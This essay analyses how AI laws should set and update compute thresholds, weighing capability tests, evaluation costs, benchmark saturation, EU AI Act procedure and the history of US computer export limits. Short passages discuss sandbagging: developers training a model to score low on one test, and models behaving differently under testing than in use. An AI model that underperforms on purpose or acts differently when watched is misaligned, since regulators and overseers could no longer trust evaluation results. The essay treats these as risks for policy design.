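The usual reply is that developers can test unfinished versions during training and stop if the results look bad. This works only if the ability appears gradually and someone tests often enough. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows what is realistic at present, which is a trigger that takes effect after the model exists but before customers have it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and paused internal work not meeting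 stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and began the release two days later.

Testing a model's capabilities before release is early enough to guard against misuse by customers, but too late to guard against theft of the weights or a model that acts against its developer's wishes during testing. A single test before release also isn't enough, because some abilities come to light only in use. According to the recital, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer after it goes on the market.

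### Which models to test

If a legal duty applies only to dangerous models, and only a test can show which models are dangerous, somebody has to choose which models to test. Testing all of them is impossible because most training runs are small, unannounced experiments.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest MMLU-Pro as the first step because most developers run it anyway. An inexpensive general test is a reasonable screen when the danger comes from general ability, as seems to be the case with hacking. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos because of its hacking skills, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* attributes those skills to the model's broader ability to understand and change complex software.

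The screen fails for specialised models. AlphaFold can't answer MMLU-Pro questions, and neither could a similar tool that helped someone design a toxin. Such models need their own test and their own rule about who must run it.

Even if a law uses a cheap test such as MMLU-Pro, it has to say which developers must run the test and report the result. In Europe, the natural choice is every provider of a general-purpose model, but the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its main indication that a model is general-purpose. The capability trigger would therefore still rely on a compute threshold. That threshold would be two orders of magnitude lower than the one it replaced, and mistakes there would have less serious consequences.

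Heim and Koessler want compute to be the first filter. They consider capability tests a better proxy for risk than compute, but they don't think developers can yet measure capabilities easily and early.

### What it costs to test 15, 150 or 1,500 models

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a test as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run, or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it. Assuming a person-day costs $1,000, a test at both limits would cost $4,000, and a basic evaluation of six such tests would cost $24,000 per model.

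Tests for dangerous abilities cost much more, because experts have to design tasks, try different ways of prompting the model and sometimes run experiments with volunteers. The table uses an invented figure of $1 million for a full evaluation of one model, and real costs could easily be several times higher or lower.

| Models | Basic evaluation of all | Full evaluation of all | Basic evaluation of all, full evaluation of 15 |
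|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $0.36 million | $15 million | $15.4 million |
| 150 | $3.6 million | $150 million | $18.6 million |
| 1,500 | $36 million | $1.5 billion | $51 million |

Fifteen is roughly the number of new models each year that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run, and 150 is close to the forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The number in the last row is near the top of the range for models above 10^23 FLOP today.

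The basic evaluation is affordable even for 1,500 models. If nine tenths of them failed the first test and testing stopped there, the total would fall from $36 million to $9 million. Skilled people may be harder to find than the money. At 18 person-days per model, evaluating 1,500 models would occupy about 120 people for a year, more than the entire safety unit that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice wanted. This estimate is probably too high, since much of the three days is set-up, which a regulator with shared software would do only once.

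The last column stays low only because the number of models that go on to a full evaluation stays at 15. A rule tied to the best models of the day might keep it there, but under a fixed capability trigger the number would keep rising. If 150 of the 1,500 models went on from the first stage to a full evaluation, those evaluations alone would cost $150 million.

Developers would presumably pay for most of this. A basic evaluation adds about 0.1% to the rental cost of a 10^25 FLOP run and 13% to that of a 10^23 FLOP run. For a 10^22 FLOP run, the evaluation costs more than the run.

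### Tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of the maximum score. When they published their own selection of benchmarks, they thought that HumanEval might already be saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close.

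SWE-bench Verified, one of the two agent tests they recommend, has done worse. It asks models to fix real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test no longer usefully measured coding ability. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has the same problem with a different measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025. By spring 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026)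 regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

Saturation of METR's tasks does the most harm to triggers that follow the frontier, including the EU's. If a law covers models with a time horizon above four hours, the tasks still work, because the law covers a model whether its horizon is 16 hours or 60. If it covers models above 40 hours, or the ten best models in the world, the tasks can't determine which models are covered.

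A trigger at a fixed level has a different problem when the regulator replaces an old test, because the new pass mark has to represent the same ability. The reference-model method handles this rather well, since the regulator can run the old reference model on the new test and use its score as the new pass mark. This requires someone to keep a working copy of the reference model, and companies may not keep copies of models they have withdrawn.

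Keeping the tests secret also helps prevent a model from seeing the answers during training, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden test sets. But a developer can't run a hidden test itself to find out whether the law covers its model.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model's test result depends on how hard the tester tries. Better prompts, more time to reason, tools and further training can all raise it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If efficiency triples every year, that is equal to 1.5 to 2.7 years of progress, so a low-effort test could understate a model's capabilities by years.

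A developer that wants to escape a duty has a reason to put little effort into testing its model. It could also train the model to do badly on one test. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight in the four-test score above, so losing ten percentage points on it lowers the total by 0.33, which is enough to bring a model that scores 1.3 down to GPT-4o's level.

Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that the regulator would prescribe the procedure in detail, ban training on the test questions, and use its own result if it got a much better one with the developer's stated method. They also expect customers to punish low scores, since companies advertise with these same benchmarks. This last argument is convincing for a company that sells a general chatbot, but much less so for dangerous abilities such as designing pathogens, where a low score would not drive customers away.

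They also argue that the tests needn't bring out a model's best performance, since they are only meant to compare models with one another. That is reasonable for a threshold defined by the most advanced models, if every developer uses the same prompts and tools. It doesn't work for a threshold defined by a fixed level of danger, because an attacker will use whatever method gets the most out of the model. A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold score below the dangerous level, but the rule then covers some harmless models, as it would with a safety margin on compute.

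Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

### Compute first, capability second

Most of these difficulties shrink if regulators use compute to select which models to test, then use the results to decide how to regulate them, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The 1,500 models in the cost example would then require a manageable number of tests, and if a model is large but harmless, its developer would face one evaluation instead of years of duties.

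The EU has a version of this in its rebuttal procedure, which lets a provider point to its model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge notes. The provider has to prove its case, and under Article 52 it is expected to succeed only "exceptionally".

The provider submits its arguments with the notification, which for a planned run can be due before training starts, so it would be arguing from forecasts about an untested model. A provider whose model the Commission designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 doesn't mention the same option for a provider that crossed the compute threshold and whose rebuttal failed. Allowing a second attempt once test results exist would be fairer and no more dangerous.

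A rebuttal also gives the developer a motive to test badly, so the regulator needs to be able to check the testing. The Commission now has that power. It sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August 2026. Some concerned model safety and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

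*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric and proposes them as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. It concedes that benchmarks saturate too quickly for the law to rely on them fully. Making the alternative optional is a problem if developers choose which measure applies, because the developer of a small, very capable model would choose compute and the developer of a large, weak one would choose the capability test. To cover small, very capable models, the law has to let the regulator use either measure.

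The same submission discusses a two-stage rule for modified models in a draft of the Code of Practice. If a model had already been through the full safety process, a developer could skip most of it for a modified version that scored no higher than the original on general benchmarks and met some other conditions. The submission would require this in most benchmark categories rather than all of them. That seems too generous, because a modification that improved a model only in chemistry could meet the requirement, and chemistry might be the category that matters.

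Two-stage designs still leave the regulator with a compute threshold to maintain, because a model below the first stage never gets tested. But a harmless model caught by that threshold only has to go through a basic evaluation, so the threshold can be much lower than the level that worries the regulator. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and developers must run a basic evaluation above 10^23. If efficiency triples each year, an average developer could train such a model below the threshold after 4.2 years, and a developer 6.4 times as efficient could do so after 2.5 years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, those times fall to two years and about 14 months.

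## Writing the rule for changing the number

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold usually also say who may change it. In the six texts below, the threshold stays the same if that person or body does nothing.

| Text | Who can change the threshold | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary" |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | "As needed on a regular basis" |
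| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, with the approval of a new board | By 1 January 2027, "and annually thereafter" |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Advice due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that |
| Miotti's draft treaty | Member states or a new international agency | Review at least once a year |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | International technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | When the body sees fit |

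President Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce the most discretion, since it set no deadline and did not list evidence the Secretary had to consider. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

SB 1047 was more specific. It would have required the agency to consider how much compute had gone into models judged likely to cause serious harm, what thresholds federal law used, and what developers, academics and others advised. The agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the separate condition that training cost more than $100 million, a figure that would have risen only with inflation. At October 2026 rental prices, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have had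 no effect.

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends "whether and how to update" the definitions, and the legislature must pass a bill to change them. The department must aim for a definition that covers frontier models. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. These criteria count against a threshold tied to the largest training run if the size of that run is secret. A recommendation made at the end of 2026 would normally lead to a new threshold in January 2028 at the earliest, by which time the largest run might be four times bigger.

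### How the European Commission can change 10^25

The European Commission can change the thresholds without new legislation. Under Article 51(3), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend them. A delegated act lets the Commission change technical parts of a law that the Parliament and Council have already passed. Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to update the thresholds. But the duty applies only "when necessary", and the AI Act sets no deadline, so it would be hard to prove that the Commission was late.

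A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, or revoke the power to adopt such acts. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

Article 51(3) also gives the purpose of an update, which is for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". This suggests that they should rise with the frontier. But the same sentence mentions algorithmic improvements, which can be a reason to lower them, as an earlier section explained.

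### The European dispute

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments are represented. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, was among the experts who supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism. (The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption of systemic risk, so presumably they wanted something easier to use.)

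The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of EU digital rules because it could change the number by itself. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

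The wider simplification then became law in July 2026 without changing the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. It also amends Article 97, which governs delegated acts, but only to add powers elsewhere in the Act, so the Commission's power over the threshold stays the same.

The original threshold was still in place when the Commission gained its power to fine providers in August 2026. As of October 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act to change the threshold.

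The case for raising the threshold rests mostly on Erben and colleagues' argument about workload. Their projections of how many models would be above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, depending on the date and the method. That range is too wide to guide hiring, but even the middle of it would be a lot of models for a new office to assess.

The French and German argument is about cost. Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and none of its models there exceeds 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore probably exempt every European developer from the heaviest duties, at least for a while. That may be good industrial policy, but how dangerous a model is does not depend on where it was developed.

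The best argument for keeping 10^25 is that the same compute now produces a much better model. If efficiency has tripled each year since 2023, a 10^25 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to a 2023 run with about 13 times GPT-4's compute. Some of the models that a higher threshold would exempt are therefore likely to be much more capable than GPT-4, which seemed frightening when legislators chose the number. Developers also know the current rule and have prepared for it.

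The Commission could instead supplement the compute threshold with tests. Erben and colleagues point out that the threshold needn't be perfect, because the Commission can individually designate a capable model below it as posing systemic risk. This power answers the worry about raising the threshold only if the Commission uses it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 while the criteria for systemic risk remained a low priority, models between the old and new thresholds would have neither a presumption of systemic risk nor a clear test for it.

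A compromise would require notification and a basic test above 10^25 FLOP, and the full set of duties only above 10^26 FLOP or when the test shows a dangerous ability. The Commission probably can't do that by delegated act, since Article 51(3) lets it change the thresholds but not the duties that follow. The 2026 amendments were the obvious chance to make this change.

### Reviewing the threshold twice a year

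Erben and colleagues' framework for adjusting the threshold starts from how many of the largest models the regulator wants to cover and whether it has the staff to assess them. The regulator then has to choose a threshold that will still work at the end of the review period. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for the compute used in the largest runs to double.

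One proposal is to hold two reviews a year. Each would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast efficiency is rising. The proposal also includes a permanent expert body to follow developments between reviews, because committees that meet only occasionally can miss a trend. An emergency procedure could deal with a sudden breakthrough, and a minimum period between changes would give developers some stability.

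Training runs typically take two to six months, so a developer could start a run under one threshold and finish under another. To help developers plan for this, the regulator would publish a non-binding range in which it expects future thresholds to fall.

The EU's procedure is slow for this timetable. If the Parliament or Council takes the full six months to consider a delegated act, the largest training run will have doubled in size before the new threshold takes effect, and doubled again by the time another replaces it. The Commission would have to set each threshold for runs up to four times as large as the largest it had measured. Perhaps a single delegated act could list thresholds for several years ahead, so the Parliament and Council would only have to consider them once.

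Companies can also game the reviews. They might time a training run to start just before a change, or reveal a very large run to push up a threshold tied to the frontier. Erben and colleagues recognise that companies could manipulate a permanent body in the same way, but think its ability to react quickly is worth the risk.

The framework would raise the threshold if tests kept showing that covered models posed little risk. But nobody has to test models below the threshold, so unless the regulator deliberately studies them, it will collect plenty of evidence for raising the threshold and hardly any for lowering it.

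The Commission can get data on models far below the 10^25 threshold, because providers of general-purpose models must record their training compute and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source models below the threshold are largely exempt, which is unfortunate because they include many of the most efficient small models. Erben and colleagues also suggest that the authorities pay for experiments to measure efficiency gains. These experiments cost too much at the frontier, so the authorities could probably fund them only for smaller models.

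### The export limit for fast computers

The United States has already tried to regulate computing with a fixed number. From the mid-1990s, the government restricted American companies' exports of computers above a certain speed to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Change announced | Limit for military buyers in those countries |
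|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The US limit on computer exports to certain countries stayed the same for almost four years, and then the government raised it five times in 30 months, by a factor of 95 in total. Civilian buyers in those countries had a higher licensing limit at first, but a 1997 law required exporters to notify the government of any sale there above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). Under the same law, a higher notification limit could take effect only 180 days after the president told Congress about it.

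Because of that wait, the old limit still covered an ordinary desktop computer, the Power Mac G4. Apple launched it in August 1999, after President Clinton had announced the new limit but before it fully applied. The machine's speed exceeded the old limit, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

By then the measure itself was failing. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective, partly because buyers could link many slower computers together. In 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

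Every change in the table raised the limit. A weapons calculation that needed 2,000 MTOPS in 1995 needed no more in 2002, so computers above the old limit hadn't become any safer. The government raised it largely because such computers had become too common to control and manufacturers were losing sales. Companies know when a limit hurts them and can lobby to raise it, but most of the people it protects don't know it exists. The European dispute has followed the same pattern so far, with two governments asking for a higher threshold on behalf of local firms.

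The comparison is imperfect because export controls applied to machines that anyone could eventually buy, whereas the largest training runs are still out of reach for nearly everyone. But it is a good reason to doubt that a regulator with complete discretion will ever lower a threshold, even if the law's purpose requires it.

### A model clause

The clause below is for a threshold that triggers notification and a basic test. Heavier duties apply only to models that do worryingly well on the test. The threshold is meant to find models with certain dangerous abilities, so it should fall as training becomes more efficient. The numbers are illustrative.

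| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The threshold identifies models that may be able to carry out the harmful tasks listed in the annex. |
| Review | The regulator publishes a decision with reasons by 1 July each year, even if it changes nothing. It reviews the threshold again within 60 days if a model below it turns out to have a listed ability. |
| Evidence | The regulator reports the smallest training run known to have produced each listed ability, a range for the yearly efficiency gain, the test results so far, and the number of developers covered. |
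| Notice | A new threshold applies to training runs that start at least six months after the decision. |
| Limits | One decision can lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten or raise it by at most a factor of three. Only the legislature can take it below 10^24 FLOP. |
| Models already trained | A model keeps the status it had when its training began. The regulator can add an older model if tests show a listed ability, or release one if tests show none. |
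| Default | If the regulator publishes no decision by 1 July, the threshold falls to one third on 1 January, unless more than 100 developers gave notice of a model in the previous year. |

The limit on raising the threshold is tighter than the limit on lowering it because the regulator will learn from tests when it has covered harmless models, but not when it has missed dangerous ones.

The six months' notice covers most training runs from start to finish. Six months would be too long to wait in an emergency, but the regulator can regulate a dangerous model individually in the meantime. Fixing a model's status when training begins also keeps old, weak models exempt. A model trained in 2023 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would stay exempt even after the threshold fell below that.

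A law for overseeing frontier models needs a different purpose and a threshold that rises by default. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and, if the regulator does nothing, rises 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch's estimate for growth in chip sales. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be about 1/66 of it after four years. By the formula used earlier for counting models, it would then cover about 27 new models a year instead of 15. That is tolerable after four years of neglect, and better than a threshold that rises too fast and ends up covering nobody.

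### A regulator that never acts

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the right level for the danger, the regulator never publishes a decision, and fewer than 100 developers give notice each year. The table leaves out the few months before the first automatic cut.

| | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Static threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Model clause | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
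| Right level if efficiency grows 3x a year | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| Right level if efficiency grows 10x a year | 10^23 | 10^20 |

If efficiency triples each year, the automatic cuts keep the threshold right for about two years. Then it reaches the floor of 10^24 FLOP and stays there. After five years it is 24 times too high, compared with 243 times for a static threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold is 11 times too high after two years. The default cuts therefore give the legislature some time, but it still has to decide what to do when the threshold reaches the floor.

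The default also gives companies just below the threshold a reason to demand a review and to supply evidence that their models are harmless, whereas under a static threshold they benefit if the regulator never meets.

A regulator could still defeat the clause by publishing the same number every July with a weak justification, but the required evidence makes that harder to get away with. If the threshold is 10^25 and the regulator's own report lists a model with a dangerous ability at 2 × 10^24, a court or a journalist can see the problem without knowing much about AI. The report won't list such models if the regulator hasn't looked for them, so the legislature also has to fund the search.

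### A formula that reaches thousands of small developers

Suppose the legislature had written a formula that lowered the threshold tenfold every year, with no floor. The threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP in three years. A training run of that size costs about $19,000, and the rough guess in an earlier section is that 2,000 to 10,000 models may already be above the lowered threshold. Many of the developers covered would be universities and small businesses.

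Under the model clause, neither an automatic cut nor a regulator's decision can lower the threshold below 10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $1.9 million, and a basic evaluation at $24,000 would add about 1.3%. A funded start-up can afford the evaluation, and hobbyists and nearly all university groups would never reach the threshold.

The floor limits how small a developer the law can reach, but not how many developers there are above it. There may be 100 to 500 models above 10^24 FLOP today. If that number grew 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold a year, the range of past growth estimates for models above 10^23, it would reach about 320 to 5,400 in two years. The top figure combines a high guess with a growth rate that is probably too high, but several hundred is quite plausible. The default therefore stops once 100 developers have given notice, a count the regulator already has. To go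 lower, the regulator has to say that it is doing so and explain how it will cope.

The stop can't remove developers who are already covered. If many more companies grow past the threshold without any cut to it, the regulator has to hire staff, simplify the test or decide to raise the number. It can raise the number only for reasons that the clause's purpose allows.

Cheaper computing will also gradually weaken the protection the floor gives small developers. If the hardware trend described earlier resumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP will cost about $70,000 in ten years, which a university group could afford. If the ability in question is still dangerous then, the legislature will have to choose between regulating that group and relying on other protections.
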